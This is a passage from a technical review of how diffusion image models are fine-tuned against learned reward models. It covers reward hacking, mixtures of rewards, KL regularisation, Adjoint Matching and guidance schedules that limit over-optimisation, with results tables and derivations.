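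SRPO also trained for ten minutes on 32 GPUs, a third of Direct-Align's time. Shorter training leaves less time for reward hacking to develop, which might explain why SRPO's images show little damage, but it cannot explain why they improved so much.

Two additional runs would separate the explanations. One would ask for realism without subtracting a penalty, and the other would subtract the penalty for a pair of words unrelated to realism. To check whether a better prompt would be enough, Shen and colleagues added realism words to the original model's prompts for 200 photographs, but SRPO's images were still significantly better. Training therefore improved the images more than prompting did, but this comparison does not show how much the subtraction contributed.

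### Words the reward model barely knows

Changing SRPO's control words can steer the model towards other styles, as long as the reward model has learned them. Shen and colleagues found that words common in HPSv2's training data worked best. "Painting", the most frequent, gave the best results, while training on the rarer "cyberpunk" produced grid-like artefacts. In a test on 200 photo prompts with a style word added, most ratings for the cyberpunk model were comparable to the original model's.

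With "Renaissance", the problem was instead that the fine-tuned model produced the style properly only when the word was also in the prompt at generation time. Combining rare words with common ones helped, so the Renaissance style used "Renaissance-style" with "oil painting", and the comic style used "anime", "comic" and "digital painting".

The vector example suggests why rare words fail. If the text encoder barely recognises a word, adding it hardly moves C, and the small difference C_1 − C_2 may point in an almost arbitrary direction. An optimiser such as AdamW rescales small gradients, so training can still take full-sized steps in that direction. The grid-like artefacts also weaken Shen and colleagues' claim that they observed no reward hacking with SRPO. That claim came from tests with three reward models, all aimed at realism and detail.

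### Mixing several rewards

An older approach is to add rewards together, in the hope that one will penalise what another overrates. Clark and colleagues trained their largest model on

10 × PickScore + 2 × HPSv2 + 0.05 × aesthetic score

The weights differ so much because the gradients of the three rewards have very different sizes. Clark and colleagues tried a few settings and chose the weights by looking at the resulting images, so they had already ruled out some bad mixtures.

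They also trained separate LoRA weights for PickScore and HPSv2 and added them together in varying proportions, which lets a user adjust the style without retraining. The combined weights produced images that were both more saturated and more detailed than the original model's, so the two styles accumulated.

Shen and colleagues object that mixing rewards only changes the size of each one and leads to a compromise between their biases. For example, they describe using CLIP, which favours underexposed images, to offset HPSv2.1's bias towards saturated ones. Their evidence is a set of images for one prompt, a girl riding a wolf through a dark forest.

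The objection is too strong mathematically. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so opposite biases can cancel. If one reward rises by 2 points per unit of redness and another falls by 1, their sum with weights 1 and 2 does not change with redness. SRPO also uses a weighted sum, with weights 1 and −1. Its advantage is that both scores come from the same image encoder, so a shared bias is likely to have a similar size in each. With two separate reward models, researchers have to find the right weights by trial, and these may differ from image to image.

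### When a second reward fills a gap

Two papers from May 2026 tested mixtures of rewards more thoroughly. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* uses a policy-gradient method with a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a noisy intermediate state. When trained on GenEval alone, the model drew the requested objects but often left out the background. Adding HPSv2.1 restored richer scenes without losing the objects.

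GenEval checks only objects, so it does not penalise an empty background, whereas HPSv2.1 scores the whole picture. Combining them differs from combining two rewards with opposite colour biases, because HPSv2.1 adds a preference that GenEval lacks.

The numerical comparison used CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval with equal weights. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Score | Original model | Trained on this reward alone | Trained on all three |
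|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.2275 | 0.3029 | 0.2772 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.1750 | 0.3642 | 0.3130 |
| GenEval | 0.2013 | 0.9758 | 0.9241 |

Joint training kept 93% of the GenEval gain but only 66% of the CLIP gain and 73% of the HPSv2.1 gain. All three scores are training rewards, so the table measures how well the optimiser works, not how much reward hacking occurs. The evidence about hacking comes from sample images.

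Those images do not show whether mixing prevents hacking or only slows training. The paper raises this problem for KL regularisation, which it found mainly delayed hacking, but it does not report the same equal-reward comparison for mixtures. It does acknowledge that mixing only reduces and delays hacking, and that shortcuts can still take over if training runs long enough.

### A separate target for each prompt

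Ba and colleagues argue that weighted sums of rewards fail because prompts differ in how high their images can score. The usual loss is a constant C minus the weighted rewards, with the same C for every prompt. C disappears from the gradient, so training keeps pushing the reward up even for a prompt whose images already score as high as good images can.

Their method, PG-OT (Pareto-frontier-guided optimal transport), gives each prompt its own target:

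1. Generate 50 images per prompt with the original model and score each with four rewards: CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP.
2. Keep the images that no other image beats, meaning that no other image scores at least as high on every reward and higher on one. Their scores form the Pareto front.
3. During training, match the scores of new, weaker images to points on the front in the way that needs the least total movement, and use the remaining distance as the loss.
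4. Remove rewards that GPT-4o judges to be causing visible damage, and go back to an earlier checkpoint.
5. Continue with the remaining rewards, updating the front from the model's own latest images.

At first, the targets are scores that the original model reached, so training gives little incentive to exceed them. In the last stage, the targets rise with the model's own output, which removes this protection against over-optimisation. The method then relies on the quality of the remaining rewards.

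Ba and colleagues compared PG-OT with other ways of training Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo. The joint domination rate again covers all four rewards. None of the models was trained on PickScore. The last column shows how often people preferred PG-OT's image to the other model's.

| Training | Joint domination (%) | PickScore | People preferring PG-OT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 22.74 | 76.3 |
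| HPS alone | 8.0 | 22.69 | 74.2 |
| HP alone | 13.7 | 22.77 | 61.3 |
| Weighted sum of four (2:3:2:3) | 13.4 | 22.68 | 79.6 |
| Average of four LoRAs | 11.2 | 22.75 | 74.2 |
| PG-OT | 17.1 | 22.82 | – |

The weighted sum did no better than HP alone on joint domination, and all four weightings that Ba and colleagues tried gave a lower PickScore than the original model. People chose PG-OT over the weighted sum at least as often as over the original model, which suggests that the weighted sum did not improve the images. In this experiment, using one good reward worked better than mixing it with weaker ones.

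Ba and colleagues describe ten annotators and 300 prompts in their human study, but every percentage matches a whole number of votes out of 93, which suggests about 93 comparisons per pair of models. The gap between 76.3% and 79.6% would then be only three votes. The lower figure for HP is harder to dismiss as chance.

The PG-OT ablation also supports dropping damaging rewards more strongly than it supports mixing rewards. With the fixed targets and all four rewards, the joint domination rate was 7.4%, barely above the 6% expected by chance. Having GPT-4o remove damaging rewards raised it to 14.9%, and the final stage raised it to 17.1%.

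### More accurate reward models

If a few good rewards matter more than many mediocre ones, a better reward model should help. Researchers usually judge a reward model by how often it agrees with people about which of two existing images is better. Fine-tuning is a harder test, because it pushes the diffusion model towards new images that the reward model overrates.

HPSv3 does well on the first kind of test. Ma and colleagues used a larger network and changed both the data and the loss. They had 9 to 19 people judge each pair in the main part of the dataset, and trained on the pairs whose labels had more than 95% confidence. They also included 57,759 high-quality photographs to show the model images that are better than generated ones. This could help prevent the glossy look of hacked images, but they chose the photographs with an aesthetic predictor, and HPSv3 may have inherited some of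 its biases.

The new loss treats each score as uncertain. HPSv3 predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for each image, and averages the predicted choice over the possible scores:

P(x_1 beats x_2) = E[1 / (1 + exp(−(r_1 − r_2)))], with r_i drawn from N(μ_i, σ_i)

The predicted probability for a doubtful pair can then be closer to 50%. This raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic but only from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3. HPSv3's ranking of 11 generators also had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, compared with 0.87 for HPSv2.

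In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues used HPSv3 to select images, not to fine-tune a generator. Their procedure picks the best of four generators for a prompt, then repeatedly picks the best image, adds noise and generates new versions from it. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the results 87% of the time over those selected with ImageReward. Selection also optimises against the reward model to some extent, and images chosen with PickScore came out over-saturated. But it can only choose among images that the generators already produce, while fine-tuning with the reward gradient can lead to images that none of them would have produced. These results therefore do not show how well HPSv3 would resist over-optimisation in direct reward fine-tuning.

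ICT and HP have been tested this way. Both come from 2025 work by Ba and colleagues on the tendency of reward models to give higher scores to images with little detail. Shen and colleagues describe the remedy as fine-tuning the reward model on a large set of high-quality images. ICT and HP predict human choices about equally well, but fine-tuning a diffusion model on ICT alone gave a joint domination rate of 7.7%, compared with 13.7% for HP.

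People never compared the HP model directly with the original, but they compared each with PG-OT, which allows an indirect estimate. Under the formula that reward models use to predict choices, the HP model would beat the original about 67% of the time. With 93 votes per comparison, that is a little over two standard errors above an even split. This is some evidence that fine-tuning produced a real improvement in the HP model, despite the edge artefacts described earlier.

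### Asking about defects

Hong and colleagues tried to fill a particular gap, the failure of existing rewards to penalise extra limbs and warped objects. Their ArtifactReward shows an image to Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, and asks whether it contains artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no":

R = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

An automated procedure improved the question put to the model without changing the model's weights. It collected images the model had misjudged, used them to propose new wordings, and kept the wordings that best separated clean images from defective ones. The final question covers irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism.

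ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 80% of the 202 test pairs, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the next best model. The tuning set had only about 200 samples, and Hong and colleagues do not make clear whether it was separate from the test pairs. If the two overlapped, the 80% figure is optimistic.

ArtifactReward was added to several existing rewards, and GPT-4o judged the images after training. The table gives results for the seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, first without ArtifactReward and then with it. The original model scored 0.547 for realism and 0.553 for aesthetics.

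| Training reward | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Object detector | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS and detector | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |

Realism rose in every case and ended above the original model's. The aesthetic score usually fell, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. These results are encouraging, but the judge was another vision-language model and may miss some of the same defects as the reward model. As with SRPO, the new reward favours much the same quality that the evaluation measures.

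None of this training used the reward's gradient. *Diffusion-DRF* takes the riskier approach of backpropagating a frozen vision-language model's feedback into a video diffusion model. Freezing the reward model does not by itself prevent hacking, since HPSv2 was also frozen when ReFL over-optimised it. A vision-language model may capture more about a scene, but its answer still has a gradient with respect to the pixels, and training can exploit any errors in that answer. The overall scores given earlier for *Diffusion-DRF* come from trained video models, so they measure more than ranking accuracy. But a higher overall score is still weak evidence against hacking, as ReFL's results on FLUX.1-dev showed.

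## Keeping the model close to its starting point

Even the best reward models make errors, so developers also limit how far fine-tuning can move the diffusion model from its starting point. Staying close to the original model helps because it learned from real images and seldom produces the strangest pictures that a reward model overrates. Some methods build the limit into the training objective, while others train without it and also use the original model when generating images.

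### Why reward alone leads to a single image

Suppose that a model draws image x with probability p(x) for some prompt. Its average reward is

E[r] = Σ_x p(x) r(x)

A model's average reward cannot exceed the highest score any image can get, and it reaches that score only when the model generates only top-scoring images. If one image scores highest, the best model under this objective generates only that image. If several images tie, any split between them is equally good, so the objective does not favour keeping more than one.

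Jena and colleagues prove this collapse lemma. They call it the inevitability of reward hacking and present it as a correction to Clark and colleagues, who had written that hacking points to deficiencies in existing rewards. The claims concern different kinds of damage, since collapse does not require a faulty reward. The lemma also describes the best possible model, and real training stops well short of that. LoRA also restricts what the model can learn, although Jena and colleagues still saw severe collapse with it.

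The lemma explains why dropout in the aesthetic predictor did not help. Let u stand for the random choice of which parts of the predictor to switch off. Averaged over u, the objective becomes

E_x[E_u[r_u(x)]] = E_x[r̃(x)], with r̃(x) = E_u[r_u(x)]

The averaged score r̃ is another reward with its own best image. Dropout might smooth out some errors, but even a high dropout rate doesn't reduce the pressure towards a single image.

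The lemma does not cover the bonus for differences between images that Clark and colleagues also tried. The average distance between two images, Σ p(x)p(x′)d(x, x′), depends on pairs and is zero for a model that always draws the same picture, so such a bonus could in principle prevent collapse. To save computation, however, they paired each image in a training batch with only one other, regardless of prompt. If the prompts came from the same 45 animal names as in their other aesthetic experiments, only about one pair in 45 shared a prompt. The bonus would then mostly have rewarded differences between animals, and a model could earn it while drawing every cat the same way. Comparing images made for the same prompt would have been a better test.

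### The KL-regularised optimum

KL regularisation subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution p and the original p_ref is

KL(p‖p_ref) = Σ_x p(x) log(p(x)/p_ref(x))

It is zero when the two are identical and becomes large when p often draws images that p_ref almost never draws. Training then maximises

F(p) = E_p[r] − β KL(p‖p_ref)

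where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best p, define

p*(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p_ref(x)) + β log Z, and substituting this into F gives

F(p) = β log Z − β KL(p‖p*)

The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero when p = p* and negative otherwise. So p* is the optimum. It can still generate every image the original model could, but multiplies the probability of each by exp(r/β) before rescaling.

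For example, let the original model draw image A with probability 0.9 and image B with probability 0.1, and let their rewards be 0 and 1. At β = 1, B's probability becomes

0.1e / (0.9 + 0.1e) = 0.23

At β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and B's probability exceeds 0.999. With a weak penalty, the model therefore collapses almost as completely as in the lemma. Because β is measured in units of reward, a value that suits one reward model can be useless for another. ImageReward's scores vary by whole points, while gains in HPSv2 are often a few hundredths.

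Now add a hacked image, which people dislike but the reward model scores at 3. The original model draws it once in 10,000 images.

| | Ordinary image (reward 0) | Good image (reward 1) | Hacked image (reward 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
| β = 1 | 77% | 23% | 0.2% |
| β = 0.5 | 54% | 44% | 2.4% |
| β = 0.25 | 4% | 24% | 72% |

As the penalty weakens, the good image becomes more common at first, then less common as the hacked one replaces it. A well-chosen β can therefore keep a hack rare if the original model rarely produced it. But if the original model produced the hacked image and the good image 10% of the time each, the hacked image would make up 65% of outputs at β = 1. KL regularisation therefore offers little protection against faults that the original model often shows, such as strong colour or a glossy finish.

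### Early stopping, a KL penalty or smaller LoRA weights

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two diffusion models' images directly. Jena and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that adds up the divergences at the individual denoising steps, and simplify each of these to the squared difference between the two models' noise predictions:

λ Σ_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_ref(x_t, c)‖²

In 2023, Clark and colleagues compared a KL penalty with two simpler measures, early stopping and LoRA scaling. They trained on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV and used PickScore to judge how well the gains carried over. They tested early stopping by evaluating checkpoints saved during the run, and LoRA scaling by multiplying the fully trained model's LoRA weights by a number below 1. The KL penalty required training a separate model at each strength.

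LoRA scaling worked best in the comparison, but the KL penalty was at a disadvantage because it was computed only at the last denoising step. Such a penalty restrains the last step directly but affects the earlier steps, which determine most of the image, only through the shared weights. LoRA scaling weakens the effect of fine-tuning at every step. PickScore also tends to overrate models trained on HPSv2, since the two share a CLIP backbone, and the comparison did not include human ratings.

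Jena and colleagues connect LoRA scaling to a penalty on the weights. Suppose that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss around it is a quadratic bowl. Add a penalty, with strength a, on the distance from the original weights, measured with the same curvature as the bowl. The new minimum is

θ = θ_ref + θ_LoRA / (1 + a)

This is LoRA scaling with a factor of 1/(1 + a). Wu and colleagues used a factor of 0.7 for FDXL, which would correspond to a = 0.43. The argument does not quite fit an over-optimised model, because its reward is usually still rising when training stops, so the weights are not at a minimum.

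Later results do not clearly favour either LoRA scaling or the KL penalty as the default. Jena and colleagues compared the two methods on reward and diversity, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. LoRA scaling tended to beat the KL penalty after training on PickScore, but the order reversed after training on HPSv2, even though Clark and colleagues had found scaling better with that reward. The two teams measured success differently, so both could be right.

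Choosing the strength of a KL penalty also takes a lot of compute. Jena and colleagues tried eight values of λ between 0.1 and 50, and each required a new run of 32 GPU-hours. With PickScore as the reward, SDXL produced its best-looking images at λ = 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and worked best at 0.1.

That breakdown is strange, because a very strong KL penalty should return the original model, which works well. The failure must therefore come from how they trained with the penalty, perhaps because a large λ made the updates unstable. Their gradients, for the penalty as well as the reward, also passed through only the last denoising step. They argue that KL regularisation fails partly because it restrains all steps equally, but in their experiments the penalty's direct training signal never reached the early steps, where they consider restraint most useful. A penalty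 trained across all the denoising steps might have done better.

### Adjoint Matching and its noise schedule

A KL penalty on a denoising chain can also aim at the wrong distribution, even with perfect training. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, trace this to the starting noise x_T. The usual penalty compares the two models' paths from the same starting noise. Fine-tuning can change which images follow from that noise, but not how often the noise itself comes up. With β absorbed into the reward, the optimum is

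p*(x_0, x_T) = p_ref(x_0, x_T) · exp(r(x_0)) / E[exp(r(x_0)) | x_T]

where the average in the denominator is over the images that the original model might draw from x_T. Because this average differs from one starting noise to another, the result is biased.

In the two-image example, the original model draws B 10% of the time in every row of the table, and the target at β = 1 is 23%.

| How the original model comes to draw B | Probability of B after fine-tuning |
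|---|---|
| from any starting noise, 10% of the time | 23% |
| from half of the starting noises, 20% of the time | 20% |
| from one starting noise in ten, every time | 10% |

In the last row, the starting noise determines the image, as it does with DDIM. Noise that leads to A cannot lead to B without breaking the original model's mapping from noise to images, so the optimum is to leave the model unchanged. The squared-difference penalties of Clark and colleagues and Jena and colleagues still allow the model to change under DDIM, but they no longer guarantee that the training target is p_ref · exp(r/β).

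Domingo-Enrich and colleagues get to the first row by adding fresh noise during sampling. If they add enough, the finished image carries no trace of x_T, so they call the schedule memoryless. For a flow-matching model with the straight-line mixture, the variance added per unit of time is

s(t)² = 2t / (1 − t)

The schedule's value is 18 at t = 0.9, 2 at t = 0.5 and 0.2 at t = 0.1. The early steps add so much noise that the state no longer depends on where it began, and the late steps add little, which lets the image settle. For models that predict noise, the schedule matches DDPM, an older random sampler. The extra noise is needed only during training. Afterwards, the model can use an ordinary deterministic sampler. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that, within the family of samplers they study, only this schedule makes that switch safe.

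One round of Adjoint Matching works as follows:

1. Generate an image with the memoryless schedule, without recording gradients for the weights.
2. Compute the reward's gradient with respect to the finished image.
3. Carry this gradient back through the chain, using the Jacobians of the frozen original model. Call the result at time t g_t.
4. At every step, train the network's velocity towards a fixed target:

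v_target = v_ref(x_t, t, c) − (t / (1 − t)) g_t

Velocity points from the image to the noise here, so subtracting g_t moves the image towards higher reward. Each target is the original model's velocity, shifted in a direction set by the reward gradient. This gives training a definite endpoint, which DRaFT lacks.

The exact gradient would also include the fine-tuned model's Jacobians. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues drop these terms because they average to zero at the optimum. Dropping them reduces the compute per update and can make the update less noisy. The product of Jacobians through the original model remains, but it only helps compute a target. The weights get their gradient from a separate regression on that target at each step.

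The KL-regularised target also turns out to protect the late steps. In the training loss, an error of a given size in the velocity counts 81 times as much at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. A simple case shows the consequence. If an image value has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and its reward is a·x_0, the best change in velocity has size

a·t / ((1 − t)² + t²)

This is 1.1a at t = 0.9, a at t = 0.5 and 0.12a at t = 0.1. The penalty thus produces a late-step discount similar to the one Shen and colleagues added by hand.

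### What Adjoint Matching preserved

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the method on their own flow-matching model, which generates 512 × 512 images. They multiplied the ImageReward score by λ for training and fixed the weight of the KL penalty at 1, so β = 1/λ. They ran each method three times and gave all methods roughly the same training time. These results use deterministic sampling. The diversity score uses distances from DreamSim, a network trained to judge visual similarity.

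| Method | ClipScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.32 | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| ReFL | 30.06 | 19.07 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.07 | 19.45 | 24.06 | 36.53 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.41 | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.65 | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

At λ = 12,500, Adjoint Matching and DRaFT-1 had almost the same HPSv2 score, but Adjoint Matching lost about a third less diversity. DRaFT-40, which backpropagates through all 40 steps, had a diversity score only 0.7 lower than Adjoint Matching's, well within the standard errors, although its ClipScore and PickScore were lower too.

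Adjoint Matching's advantage over DRaFT-1 could have come from effectively training less, since a shorter run also preserves diversity. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues therefore compared Adjoint Matching at several values of λ with DRaFT-1 stopped after different numbers of iterations. They report that Adjoint Matching gave better trade-offs between diversity, prompt matching and HPSv2. This is good evidence that regularisation can do more than slow training down, at least for diversity, although it comes from automatic scores rather than human ratings.

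The values of λ also raise doubts about how much of the result the theory explains. If two images are equally likely under the starting model and one scores 0.01 higher on ImageReward, the target distribution at λ = 1,000 makes that image e¹⁰ times as likely as the other. At λ = 12,500, the factor is e¹²⁵. Both targets therefore consist almost entirely of images near the maximum score. The trained models kept much more variety, and raising λ 12.5-fold changed them only moderately. They had probably not come close to their targets, so limited training must have helped keep them near the starting model.

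### Holding back the early steps only

Jena and colleagues apply their remedy, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), after training. At each denoising step they run both the original and the fine-tuned model and average the two noise predictions:

ε = γ(t) ε_ref + (1 − γ(t)) ε_θ, with γ(t) = 1 − ((T − t)/T)^p

The original model has full influence at the start of denoising, where t = T, and none at the end. The exponent p controls how long that influence lasts.

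| Point in the chain | Original model's share, p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.8T | 80% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| t = 0.5T | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| t = 0.2T | 20% | 36% | 67% |

A user can try different values of p without retraining, but running two models roughly doubles the computation needed to generate each image. The schedule acts mainly on the early steps, whereas LoRA scaling also weakens the fine-tuned style in the late steps.

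To measure diversity, Jena and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts and compared them with the original model's images. FID rises when every image shifts to a new style, even if the images remain as varied as before, so they added a spectral distance, which compares how widely the image features spread along their main directions, regardless of their average. They also measured recall, the share of the original model's range that the new images still cover.

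After training on PickScore, AIG gave the best trade-off between reward and diversity on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. LoRA scaling was competitive on FID but had lower recall and a larger spectral distance, especially on SDXL. AIG's advantage was smaller after training on HPSv2. In the user study described earlier, participants viewed nine images from each model at a time and also preferred AIG to the unregularised DRaFT model for variety. They saw no loss in prompt matching. The study did not include the KL penalty or LoRA scaling, so the evidence that AIG beats them comes from automatic scores.

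AIG does little about drift in style, because the fine-tuned model controls the final steps. Jena and colleagues noticed that reward training made images more cartoon-like, which lowered the CLIP score on prompts that asked for a photo. AIG kept more of the fine-tuned style than LoRA scaling, so it did slightly worse on those prompts. SGPO, the staged method by Yan and colleagues, instead pulls the late steps back towards the original model.

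AIG also assumes that each kind of image the original model draws has a high-scoring version nearby. That is reasonable if the reward is for better lighting. It fails if the prompt specifies three cats and the original model has already produced a layout with two, as Jena and colleagues acknowledge. Staying close to the original model in the early steps preserves that model's layout mistakes as well as its variety.

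### Does KL regularisation prevent hacking or delay it?

Much of the recent work on KL regularisation comes from methods that use only the reward's value. Several of them start from the optimum p* and rearrange it:

r(x, c) = β log(p*(x|c)/p_ref(x|c)) + β log Z(c)

Training could fit the right-hand side to the reward directly if Z were known, but computing Z would require a sum over all possible images. Proximal Reward Difference Prediction (PRDP, 2024) takes two images for the same prompt and trains the model to predict the difference between their rewards. Z is the same for both images, so it cancels. PRDP was designed to make training stable on large sets of prompts. Stable training helps a model approach p*, but it does not prevent hacking if p* favours hacked images.

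*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a group of images by subtracting the group's average from each reward. To estimate log(p_θ/p_ref) for an image, the method adds noise to it and compares how accurately the trained model and the reference predict the velocity. The trained model learns to denoise high-reward images better than the reference does, and low-reward images worse.

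Their reference model moves during training, because a fixed one becomes a poor guide once the fine-tuned model has changed a lot. This can defeat the purpose of the penalty. If each round reaches its optimum and the result becomes the next reference, then after n rounds the distribution is

p_n(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp(n·r(x)/β)

Ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. In the two-image example, B's probability would rise from 0.23 to over 0.999, even though each round stayed close to the one before.

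Zhu and colleagues prevent this drift with a second KL penalty, of strength β_0, that keeps the model close to the original throughout training. If training converges, the moving reference and the current model coincide, and the optimum becomes p_ref · exp(r/β_0). The moving reference then affects how fast training reaches the optimum, but not the optimum itself.

They use the original model with classifier-free guidance as the anchor, although they train and sample the new model without guidance. People normally use the guided version, so it is the more sensible starting point. However, the new model would learn to imitate guidance even without a reward, so part of any improvement over the unguided original could come from the anchor.

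A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model slows learning from the beginning, when the model still has room to improve, whereas reward hacking tends to come later. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the penalty weak while the reward is low and strengthen it once the reward is high. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and on a reward for legible text, and reported fast learning and less reward hacking, judged by preference scores that they did not train on. Their method changes several things at once, so this result does not show how much the adaptive penalty contributed.

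*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, published two months later, reaches the more sceptical conclusion that KL regularisation mainly delays hacking. A KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but when runs with and without the penalty reached similar rewards, they showed similar hacking, such as recurring colours and templates under preference rewards.

Comparing runs at equal reward is the right test, because a run whose reward rises more slowly will look less hacked at any given point in training. Many reports of a benefit from KL regularisation do not control for this difference in speed. However, the finding is qualitative and concerns policy-gradient training, so it may not carry over fully to direct reward fine-tuning.

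The theory makes the result less surprising than it sounds. Among all distributions with the same average reward, p* is the one closest to the original model, so a KL penalty should find the least disruptive way of raising the score. But the least disruptive way can still be a hack. The formula multiplies each image's probability by

exp(r/β) = exp(r*/β) · exp(e/β)

and so treats true preference and the reward model's error alike. If the original model often draws glossy pictures and the reward model overrates gloss, more gloss is a cheap way to gain reward with or without a penalty. At equal reward, the two runs could then look much the same.

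Diversity is different, because collapse onto a few images produces a high KL divergence from the starting model regardless of the reward model's errors. This may be why Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found an advantage in diversity at similar HPSv2 scores, while *Explicit Critic Guidance* reported no advantage in the kind of hacking. The two results concern different kinds of damage, but they also come from different training methods. Measuring both kinds of damage in the same runs, at the same reward, would test this explanation.

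### Close in noise, far apart in images

Keeping a model close to its starting point also requires a useful measure of closeness. This need is clearest in methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust the starting noise for each image to raise its reward. ReNO, for example, discourages extreme noise by penalising the length of the noise vector. MIRA (2025), which presents another method for optimising images at generation time, argues that limiting the noise is not enough to prevent reward hacking and that the limit has to apply to the images themselves.

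Stable Diffusion's starting noise for a 512 × 512 image has 16,384 values, and nearly every random draw has a length close to √16,384 = 128. A penalty on the noise's length therefore keeps it near a sphere of radius 128 but leaves its direction free. With a deterministic sampler, almost every image the model can generate, including the hacked ones, starts from a point near that sphere, so the penalty rules out few of them. Keeping the new noise close to the old noise is stricter, but even a slight change at the start can make the later steps produce a different object.

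The squared-difference penalty on noise predictions has a related problem. The same change in predicted noise moves the one-step prediction much further at an early step than at a late one, so a penalty with the same λ at every step restrains the early steps least. Penalising the change in the one-step prediction instead would remove this imbalance by restraining the early steps much more strongly.
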